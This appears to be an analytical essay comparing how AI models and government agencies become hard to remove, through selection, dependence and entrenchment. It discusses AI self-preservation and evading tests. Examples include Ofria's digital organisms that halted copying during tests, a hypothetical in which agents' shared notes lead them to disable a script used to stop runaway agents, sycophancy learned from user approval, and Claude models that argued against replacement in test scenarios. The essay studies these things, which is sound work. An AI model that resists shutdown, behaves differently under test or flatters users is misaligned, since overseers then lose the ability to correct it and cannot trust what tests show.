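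Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of the agents in a large population are hard to remove. In each round, companies keep 90% of the hard-to-remove agents and 80% of the rest, then fill the gaps with copies of randomly chosen survivors. The ratio of hard-to-remove agents to the others grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, per round. After 39 rounds, hard-to-remove agents make up about half the population, without any company wanting them or any agent trying to survive.

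The result depends on nobody selecting against the trait. If the companies also check their agents each round and catch more than about 11% of the hard-to-remove ones, those agents become rarer instead.

### Marginal and full Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, because very different processes can meet them.

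They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. His paper *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) examines problem cases for brief definitions of natural selection. His 2009 book defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things with the capacity to evolve by natural selection. According to *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he arranges these populations along a spectrum from marginal to paradigm cases. A population's position depends partly on how faithfully its members copy themselves, whether small changes in design tend to make small differences to success, and how much success depends on the members' own characteristics rather than luck.

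Empires are a marginal case because one can outgrow another without producing any clear offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal because, although they copy themselves very well, the copies don't vary, so there are no differences for selection to act on. Borel's coin tossers would also be far from a paradigm case, since the pairs that lasted were no better at tossing coins than the rest.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems fall short of full Darwinian evolution in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose which changes to try and which systems to keep.

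### The comparison with domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. By this criterion GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among slightly varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

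Breeders can select against traits that nature favors. Owners have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds are gentle and obedient as a result. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, so those conditions can't be enough to make a population selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's broad definition but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

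Competition might still produce traits that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These pressures work on airlines because disasters are obvious, whereas a customer may not find out that a coding agent is hard to remove until she tries.

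Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers understand AI systems much less well than aircraft. They point out that breeders also worked for centuries without knowing any genetics, and occasionally produced poisonous potatoes. The comparison is less reassuring for AI traits that appear only in rare circumstances, such as an attempted shutdown, because poisonous potatoes make people ill fairly soon.

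A system that understands which traits its developers want could pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish to do this, so the pretense can't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could build up selfishness gradually only if developers missed it in generation after generation. This is a good reply to the claim that selection among released systems creates selfishness, but training might create it, and selection can then spread it. The table shows the hard-to-remove agents again, now with a check that catches 20% of those whose trait is visible and none of those whose trait is hidden.

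| Type of agent | Kept by companies | Passes the check | Remains after each round | Change per round, relative to easy-to-remove agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to remove | 80% | 100% | 80% | None |
| Hard to remove, visibly | 90% | 80% | 72% | Falls by 10% |
| Hard to remove, but hidden | 90% | 100% | 90% | Grows by 12.5% |

The check selects against the visible trait but not the hidden one, so over many rounds the companies would see fewer and fewer agents fail it while the number of hard-to-remove agents grew.

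### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios they expect cheating, parasitism and deception, which have appeared even in very simple digital worlds such as Tierra, where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

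Müller and colleagues draw a distinction close to Boudry and Friederich's, but they are much less confident that breeders will stay in control. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as fur color or milk taste, which don't help an animal escape. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because they have more of it. Selecting for cognitive ability may therefore weaken human control even while humans still make every choice.

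In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry returns to chess programs, noting that they have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But these programs get better only at chess. An AI system that gets better at writing software, reading its operators' messages and finding security flaws is acquiring skills it could use to avoid removal.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the choosing. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Müller and colleagues think a population of such models is more like an ecology than a farm, because a developer may select for obedience while later users select for the ability to hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred for whatever they liked, and that such varied preferences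 make AI systems less likely to all converge on one trait. He is probably right about traits that some users want and others don't. But being hard to remove could help an agent last whatever its users want, so their differing tastes wouldn't necessarily cancel that advantage.

Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving toward an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version is better. The agents also improve at modifying themselves. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving coding problems, so he classifies the process as breeding. His classification seems correct by Müller and colleagues' own definition.

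But breeding by test has a weakness. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade the control. Antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria in the same way.

### How Ofria's digital organisms evaded deletion

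The same thing has happened to computer programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs, including one from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster.

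Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Improvements in copying speed would have confused the results, so he tried to block them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest.

Copying speeds held steady at first, then started to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying, so during the test they seemed not to reproduce at all. Back in the main population, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

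Some mutants happened to carry code that halted copying when the test inputs arrived. The system deleted fast mutants without this code and kept those that had it, so no organism needed to know what a test was. Without the test, an organism would have gained nothing by halting copying on certain inputs.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but speeds kept rising, because organisms now performed the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance that it skips the task in the test and performs it on a later occasion is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 25%, when *p* is one half. Lehman and colleagues also use one half to show how an organism could evade the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent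 and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These organisms show that a system can behave differently under test without any reasoning. If a language model behaves well only when developers are testing it, that alone doesn't prove it has a plan.

Ofria's digital organisms provide little evidence about whether selection among released language models has made them behave differently under test. The organisms copied themselves, mutated and passed on their code over many generations, whereas a company develops and releases far fewer models, and people decide which ones to copy. A language model can also learn what a test is from human writing and reason about what the testers want to see, which the organisms could not do. If a model behaves differently under test, reasoning or imitation may be a better explanation than selection among released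 models.

### Systems that copy themselves without human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision and compete for resources over many generations, selection could make them aggressive and determined to avoid being switched off. In a July 2026 letter to PNAS, Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close this scenario is.

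In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't claim that evolution produced this ability, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, they want regulation before anyone can be sure of the danger.

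Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. He also argues that deception, in the biological sense, must benefit the deceiver's survival or reproduction, and that a deployed model's spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. The claim about spread may be true of a single conversation, but it is less plausible across a series of releases, because a model that misleads its evaluators may be released when an honest one would not, and developers may base later models on it.

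Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the dispute is largely about how near and how serious the danger is. He expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses, which defenders have kept in check for decades. But in *The Selfish Machine?* he and Friederich had classed most computer viruses as marginal because their copies don't vary. Success against mostly unvarying viruses is a poor guide to how well defenders would contain programs that evolve, although some viruses already rewrite their own code.

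An AI system that copies itself once is still a long way from a population that evolves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators look for five properties:

- The system can start new instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code carry over from one instance to the next.
- Something changes them, such as further training or the system's own edits.
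- Rewards, tests, sales or the evasion of controls favor some versions over others.
- The system has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computers.

A coding agent could have all five without any change to its weights. Suppose each instance reads a shared file of working notes, adds to it and starts new instances, and the notes from the most productive instances reach the most new ones. One instance writes that the nightly cleanup script ruins long jobs and should be disabled. Instances that follow this advice finish more work, so the note spreads. If engineers also use the script to stop runaway agents, selection among the notes has produced shutdown resistance, even if no instance considered its own survival.

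Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of which prompts, memories and model versions descend from which. Engineers could then trace the note to its origin, much as Ofria caught his organisms by following their ancestry instead of relying on a test.

### How this differs from selection among organizations

Like government agencies, today's language models don't reproduce on their own. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey describes such AI systems as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain them repeatedly, and each version keeps improvements from earlier ones. The Port Authority of New York likewise took on new work over the decades without producing new port authorities.

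Copying preserves far more of an AI system than of an organization. A legislature can give a new agency the same charter as an old one, but it can't copy the old staff's skill at winning allies. Someone who downloads a model's weights and trains them a little further keeps almost all of the model's traits, including ones that nobody has noticed. A hidden tendency to resist shutdown could spread from one popular model to thousands of derived ones if the further training didn't remove it.

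AI systems can also go through more rounds of selection than organizations in the same time. The 39 rounds in the earlier example would take just over three years at one round a month, but nearly four centuries at one round a decade, which might be a realistic pace for agencies. Hendrycks expects the interval to shrink to minutes once AI systems design their own successors. As long as people choose each release, though, their testing and buying decisions set the pace, and frequent releases give them more chances to select against a trait they have noticed.

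The people who choose also face different pressures. A minister who keeps a badly run agency may lose an election, but the ministry will continue to exist. Most AI developers are firms, which are themselves subject to selection. If customers prefer agents with fewer restrictions, a developer that selects for obedience may go out of business, leaving its rivals to do the selecting. Users can also influence the choice, for instance by objecting when a developer retires a model they have grown attached to.

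## Entrenchment of organizations and of AI models

When users object to a model's retirement, they make that model harder to remove, whether or not it has rivals or does anything to defend itself. This is entrenchment, and it can protect even a store of gas. The United States government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply its airships. Boin and colleagues list it among the bodies that Congress eliminated in 1995, long after the airships had gone. But the Helium Privatization Act of 1996 ordered only a gradual sale, and by then hospitals, laboratories and chip makers relied on the gas. In 2013, when the program was about to shut down, Congress passed another law to keep it selling helium.

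### Protection that founders build in

Founders can make an agency hard to remove before anyone depends on it. If a president creates an agency by executive order, the next president can abolish it the same way. If Congress creates it by statute, abolishing it normally takes another statute, which needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

Suppose that in each four-year term the agency's opponents have an even chance of holding the presidency and an independent, even chance of holding each chamber of Congress. Opponents who need only the presidency get an opportunity in half of all terms, or once every eight years on average, while those who also need both chambers get one in an eighth of terms, or once every 32 years. The real gap is smaller, because a party that wins the presidency often wins Congress in the same election.

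A board also slows down a hostile president. If five members serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, and a new president needs about three years to appoint a majority. A limit on how many members may come from one party makes a loyal majority even harder to assemble. An agency with a single head has no such delay. The protection works only if the president can't dismiss board members early.

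The political scientist David Lewis, whose work Boin and colleagues set out to test, found that agencies with such protections are less likely to be terminated. He was also concerned that presidents have little control over a growing number of agencies. Founders plan the protections, but these work just as well against the founders' own allies if those allies later decide that the agency was a mistake. The protections also remain in effect after the founders retire, and may still help to keep the agency open fifty years later, when everyone who planned them may be dead.

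### Dependence that builds up later

Other protection accumulates without anyone planning it. Suppose closing an agency would save $60 million a year. That is 40 cents for each of 150 million taxpayers, and few of them would write to a legislator about it. If the $60 million goes to 300 suppliers, each would lose an average of $200,000 a year, and most would write. Clients who would lose a service have similar reasons to object.

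Past spending also protects an agency, because a replacement would have to build its own version of what the agency already has. If an agency has spent $80 million on a computer system, that spending is no reason to keep the agency open, since closing it would not recover the money. But a new agency would need its own system. If the old agency costs $10 million a year to run, and a better one would cost $8 million a year plus $20 million to set up, the change takes ten years to pay for itself, so a minister who expects to be in the job for two years has little reason to start it.

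Ending an agency also takes work, because somebody has to draft the bill, find time for it, settle the staff's pensions and decide who will perform the duties that other laws assign to the agency. DeLeon counted this initial effort among the main obstacles to termination. Keeping the agency usually takes only another budget like last year's. A sunset clause reverses this default by ending an organization on a set date unless legislators renew it. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal organizations from President Roosevelt's first term, and 11 had a sunset clause.

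### Why early arrangements harden

The political scientist Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) why such costs tend to grow. Under increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step on it more attractive compared with the alternatives. He illustrated this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the share of red rises from a half to two-thirds, while the hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The mixture eventually stabilizes at a ratio that depends heavily on the first few random draws.

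Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them could apply to an agency that licenses security guards. The agency pays once to set up a register, and each further license costs little (set-up costs). Firms get better at filling in its forms and following its rules (learning). Insurers and police forces use its license numbers because everyone else does (coordination). Colleges open training courses because they expect the license to last, which makes it more likely to last (expectations). A better scheme that legislators narrowly rejected in the first year might be impossible to pass by the twentieth.

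Pierson thinks these effects are often stronger in politics than in markets, because badly designed political institutions seldom have competitors that could replace them, politicians tend not to consider effects beyond the next election, and founders often deliberately make institutions hard to change.

Entrenchment does not require a population. If a country had only one licensing agency, that agency's termination hazard could still fall each year as more people came to rely on it. In the earlier example of a thousand agencies, by contrast, selection lowered the average hazard while each agency's own hazard stayed the same. Entrenchment does not require a plan either, since the insurers and the police were acting only in their own interests. A shrewd director might encourage them to rely on the agency, and then both reasoning and entrenchment would help it survive.

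Increasing returns make removal harder, but a determined majority can still achieve it, as Congress did when it closed the Bureau of Mines. The theory also explains the Port Authority of New York's survival better than its expansion into running airports.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu. The change broke some users' carefully built workflows, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that several announced they had canceled their subscriptions in protest.

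The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Four days later he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal (Willison, 2025). In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on for their work.

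On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, six months after restoring it. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

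That percentage partly reflects OpenAI's choices. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save the model, describes a petition that objected to the figure because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not select GPT-4o at all. Even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people, since Fortune (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025.

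The campaign, known as Keep4o, continued, and its main petition had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. According to 量子位, supporters first asked OpenAI to bring the model back, then to publish its weights, and then at least not to delete them, without getting a reply. Outside software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), but OpenAI has scheduled the remaining standard versions there to shut down on January 14, 2027.

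The protests in August 2025 evidently made the model harder to remove, since OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. Over the next six months, the company made removal easier by adding some of what people missed to other models. British ministers did much the same when they closed a public body and moved its functions elsewhere.

### Whether the model created the attachment

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from the week after the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. About 13% mentioned depending on the model for work or similar practical uses, and about 27% expressed a personal bond. One user had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A user who thinks this way can't simply switch to a competitor and can only protest.

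Wu's much larger collection, 61,846 posts up to March 2026, shows a similar pattern. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. Both collections consist of posts under the campaign's hashtag, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of how many users cared.

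GPT-4o's behavior very probably helped to create these bonds. People described it as warm and attentive, and its training had favored replies that people liked. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like a reply among the factors OpenAI considers when setting rewards. An update in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger so much that OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. That version was in use too briefly to explain attachments that formed over months, but it shows how training on approval can make a model more flattering and validating.

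*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This worry is reasonable whatever the model was aiming at. Commuters will also defend a tunnel that saves them an hour a day, even though the tunnel has no goals.

GPT-4o's warmth would be a survival strategy only if the model were warm because warmth made its removal less likely. The rewards OpenAI describes depended on the quality of replies and on whether people liked them, and a model can earn such rewards without representing its own retirement. Better evidence of a strategy would be a model that became warmer after learning of a plan to replace it, but only toward people who could influence the decision. Even then, the model might be imitating a character who does this.

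Some chatbot personas write explicitly about being preserved. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong essay, describes personas whose messages are posted online by users, where future models might learn from them. Its author had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that there were thousands. Some readers thought the users were driving the behavior and the chatbot was reflecting their ideas back at them. The author was increasingly convinced that words such as "trying" apply to the personas but still saw room for doubt. Selection is another possible explanation, since a persona that happens to ask people to share its words will turn up online more often than one that doesn't.

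### Software and business processes built around one model

Businesses can depend on a model without being fond of it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners about plugins, chatbots and automated steps that someone set up in 2024 or 2025 and hasn't touched since. The model's name may be in a settings database where nobody thinks to look. OpenAI's suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less for the same amount of text, but it reasons before answering by default, which can slow it down, raise the total cost and break older plugins.

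Companies that paid to fine-tune GPT-4o lose those versions on the same day they lose the original. They also won't be able to train new ones on OpenAI's self-serve platform, which closes to its last customers on January 6.

Some dependence grows with use, as Pierson would expect. On OpenAI's developer forum, a comment under *Deprecation notice* asked for a year's warning before OpenAI retires any embedding model. These models convert documents into lists of numbers so that software can search the documents by meaning. Numbers from different models generally aren't comparable, so a customer that changes models has to convert its whole archive again, and the archive grows every year.

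Yet these costs have not stopped OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months for GPT-4o, and Digital Matters found no stated reason. Such costs protect a model only if they affect the people who decide whether to keep it. When legislators close an agency, its clients can vote against them at the next election. When a model's retirement breaks a software company's plugin, the company mostly has to repair it at its own expense, and OpenAI's revenue changes only if that customer leaves or pays to keep using the model. Some developers may be able to get dedicated capacity from OpenAI after a shutdown date.

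If OpenAI published the weights, anyone with a copy and a suitable computer could decide to keep running the model. Without the weights, some users tried to get around OpenAI's decision by building their own substitutes. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described these substitutes shortly before the February retirement.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve retired models

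Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model available to the public. Anthropic relied on this difference in November 2025 when it promised to preserve the weights of models it has released or uses heavily inside the company. Like the protection that founders give an agency, the promise is meant to bind later managers. It is weaker than a statute because Anthropic could abandon it without a legislature's approval.

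Anthropic also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement. They included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then developed a procedure and published a trial support page.

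Anthropic not only stored Claude Opus 3 after retiring it but also kept it available to subscribers. When the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review the essays and post them unedited. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not committed to doing the same for other models.

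One reason Anthropic gives for its general policy of preserving model weights is that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Shutdown resistance in a few models therefore helped bring about a policy that covers many others, including models that never resisted.

But resisting in tests did not keep Claude Opus 4 in service. It had argued for its continued existence in fictional scenarios, yet Anthropic retired it on June 15, 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*, and requests to it through Anthropic's API now fail. Subscribers could still use Opus 3, which had told its interviewers that it was "at peace" with retirement. Two models are too few for a general rule, but in this case people's affection for a model seems to have mattered more than a model's own arguments for staying in service.

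## What the records of government agencies show

Government agencies have left much longer records than AI models. The United States Government Manual, the official directory of federal agencies, has an appendix listing those that have ended since 1933. Researchers can use it to count them and to check whether agencies with a particular defense against being ended lasted longer.

### Why the two best-known counts disagree

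Herbert Kaufman compared the federal organizations of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 of the 175 on his earlier list, about 15%, had disappeared. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onward and found that 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. That is 59%, although his article gives 62%.

Much of the disagreement comes from which organizations each of them counted. An agency founded in 1933 and closed in 1943 is on neither of Kaufman's lists, so he could not count its closure. Such short lives were common. Boin and colleagues' 2010 study of 63 organizations from President Roosevelt's first term found that about half had lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also looked only at bodies inside executive departments, many of which did the core work of the state, and he admitted that his selection favored continuity.

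Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently. According to Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kaufman considered an organization alive as long as it kept its boundaries without interruption. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if the staff carried on. By Lewis's rule, the National Archives, founded in 1934, became a new agency in 1949, when it moved into the General Services Administration with a new name and extra duties. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, object that the Archives kept the same leader, staff and building.

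The table adds the New Deal study and a 2016 study by the same Dutch-led group. Each yearly hazard except Kaufman's is the number of endings divided by agency-years, the total number of years the agencies existed. Kaufman's is the constant yearly rate at which 15% of agencies would end in fifty years.

| Study | Organizations | What counts as an ending | Ended | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
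| Kaufman, 1976 | 175 that existed in 1923 | Loss of separate boundaries | 27 | 0.3% |
| Lewis, 2002 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition, or a new name, location and functions together | 251 | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues, 2010 | 63 created from 1933 to 1936 | Abolition, merger or split | 47 | 2.5% |
| Boin and colleagues, 2016 | 142 independent agencies, 1933 to 2011 | Abolition, merger, absorption or split | 74 | 1.5% |

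Kuipers and colleagues give a much lower yearly termination rate for Lewis's agencies, 1.2%, because they divide the share that ended by the length of the whole study period. Most of the agencies existed for only part of that period, so a rate per agency-year is the better measure.

Lewis's broad definition raises his count, but it can't explain the whole gap with Kaufman. In the 2016 study, only eight of the 74 agencies that ended had merged with another body or been absorbed or replaced by one. The other 66 had closed outright. Federal agencies as a group are far from immortal, though the old core departments that Kaufman studied may be nearly so.

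### Which agencies were more likely to end

The 2016 study covers 4,885 agency-years. Boin and colleagues estimated hazard ratios with a Cox model, which compares the agencies that ended at a given age with others that had reached the same age. A hazard ratio of 2 means that an agency with some feature is twice as likely to end in a given year as an otherwise similar agency without it, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as likely. If an ordinary agency has a 1.5% chance of ending each year, a ratio of 3.3 raises that to about 5% and lowers the chance of lasting another ten years from 86% to 60%.

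The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors that the study reports.

| Feature of the agency or year | Hazard ratio | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the smallest quarter | 3.3 | 2.0 to 5.4 |
| Sunset clause | 2.8 | 1.4 to 5.7 |
| Each step toward a weaker legal origin | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Mission change one year before a legislative intervention | 7.4 | 3.2 to 17 |
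| Mission change two years before | 4.1 | 1.6 to 10 |
| Mission change two years after | 0.12 | 0.01 to 1.0 |

Legal origin has four levels: an act of Congress, a reorganization plan, an executive order, and a departmental or military order. An agency founded by executive order is two levels below one founded by an act, so its hazard is about 1.6 × 1.6, or 2.5 times as high. Lewis also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. But Kaufman saw no difference. Kuipers and colleagues reviewed six studies that tested whether a legal basis helps agencies survive, and three found that it did while three found no effect.

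Small agencies may be vulnerable because they are weakly entrenched, with fewer suppliers and clients who would miss them, or they may just be easier to close. Better evidence of entrenchment comes from *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), which starts from the idea that politicians can't undo the closure of an agency and that replacing one is expensive. If so, a government short of money might put off closures, and Carpenter and Lewis found that closures were less likely during deficits and more likely during surpluses. A later study by Park found no significant effect.

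In Lewis's data, an agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The hazard was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. An agency created under one party's full control was in most danger once the other party had full control.

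Performance seems to have mattered much less to an agency's survival. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that those that missed their performance targets were no more likely to end than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and the replacements performed no better. Selection among such agencies would therefore do little to favor those that perform well.

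### Changing the mission before and after a new law

Kaufman thought that agencies survive by adapting. Hannan and Freeman's theory of structural inertia implies that changing the core of an organization is dangerous. Boin and colleagues tested both ideas by comparing each agency's mission statement in the Manual from one year to the next and counting every purpose added or removed. Forty-two agencies never changed their statements, while 13 changed theirs at least 20 times.

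Adding or removing purposes had no clear effect on an agency's survival, and neither did leaving its mission alone. The timing of a change seemed to matter much more. Boin and colleagues looked at changes made close to an act of Congress that affected the agency. Changes made one or two years before the act were associated with a much higher risk of termination, and changes made two years after it with a much lower risk. The researchers conclude that an agency does best to wait for its orders and then follow them. They suggest that an agency that changes without being told to may attract attention and give the impression that something is wrong.

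An agency may already have been in danger when it changed its mission. Leaders who hear that Congress is unhappy have good reason to rewrite the mission before Congress acts, as Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission sharpened its focus when it expected cuts. The danger would then have caused the change, and the change might even have helped the agency survive. The study doesn't measure each agency's political support, so it can't rule this out.

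The timing results also rest on very few cases. Changes in the year before an intervention occurred in only 1% of agency-years, or about 49, and the study's summary statistics imply about five closures in those years. Changes two years after an intervention occurred in about 60 agency-years, with roughly one closure, which is what the average hazard would predict. The low ratio of 0.12 appears only after the model adjusts for other features, including other mission changes that often fell in the same years. An agency also has to survive an intervention before it can respond to it, so the agencies that changed later may already have been more likely to survive.

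Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues later found the same pattern, but in the same 142 agencies, so this is not independent confirmation.

A mission statement is also a crude measure of strategy. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that an agency may rewrite its statement without changing its work, or change its work through many small steps that never reach the statement. The Youth Justice Board's leaders spent years befriending police chiefs and magistrates, which would not appear in a directory. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that agencies deliberately preserve themselves by redesigning their missions in advance, and it provides almost no evidence about lobbying or building alliances.

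### How founding design worked for the New Deal organizations

The 63 organizations created in Roosevelt's first term are a useful test of founders' foresight because they all began under the same president, in the same economic crisis. By 2007 only 16 were left, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Boin and colleagues found that some protective features were dangerous at first. Their estimates give an organization run by a board or commission a hazard ratio, compared with one run by a single administrator, of

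exp(3.447 − 1.851 ln *t*),

where *t* is its age in years. At two years old, a board-run organization was nearly nine times as likely to end. The ratio reached 1 at about six and a half years, and by twenty it was down to 0.12. Independence from any larger department followed a similar course, turning from a liability into an advantage after about five and a half years.

A board might become more useful with age, for instance because it matters most when a hostile president takes office. The first Republican president after Roosevelt took office in 1953, when these organizations were at least 16 years old. But selection could produce the same reversal even if no board became more useful. If the weaker board-run organizations closed early, those still open after 20 years would be unusually sturdy, as in the earlier example of a thousand agencies.

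Sunset clauses had no significant effect in this group, though they nearly tripled the hazard of termination in the 2016 study. Some organizations outlived their planned end. Boin and colleagues speculate that opponents may leave an agency alone if they expect it to close anyway, while its staff work hard to prove it indispensable. This would be a case of reasoned self-preservation, but Boin and colleagues had no evidence of what the staff were thinking.

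Many of the organizations closed when their work ended. The eight created to relieve poverty and unemployment lasted about eight years on average. Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress during 83% of the closures, so most of these organizations closed under the party that founded them. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, closed none of them.

### Competition and the loss of the founding president

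Organizational ecologists expect similar organizations to compete for limited resources when there are too many of them. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues applied this idea to the 142 independent agencies, which compete for money and political support even when their work is quite different. The number of agencies operating in a given year ranged from 47 to 75. The hazard of an agency ending fell as that number rose toward 66, then climbed. Above 66, a 10% increase in the number of agencies was associated with a hazard about 19% higher.

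This is some evidence of selection through competition, but the number of agencies reached 66 in 1973 and never fell below that again, so the "crowded" years are mostly the recent ones. The analysis adjusts for federal revenue and wars, but some other change since the 1970s, such as greater hostility to government, could also have raised the hazard.

Crowding seemed to hurt an agency mainly after the president who founded it had left office. For those agencies, the model implies that an increase from 70 agencies to 75 multiplies the hazard of closure by 23. That estimate is hard to believe because the analysis is based on only 74 closures, but it is plausible that a founding president protects an agency.

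The ages at which agencies ended also fit it. In the study's simplest model, agencies between their third and ninth years were about 3.3 times as likely to end at any given time as agencies in their first three. Kuipers and colleagues call this the danger of adolescence, a period when an agency's creators may be gone and it has not yet built enough support of its own.

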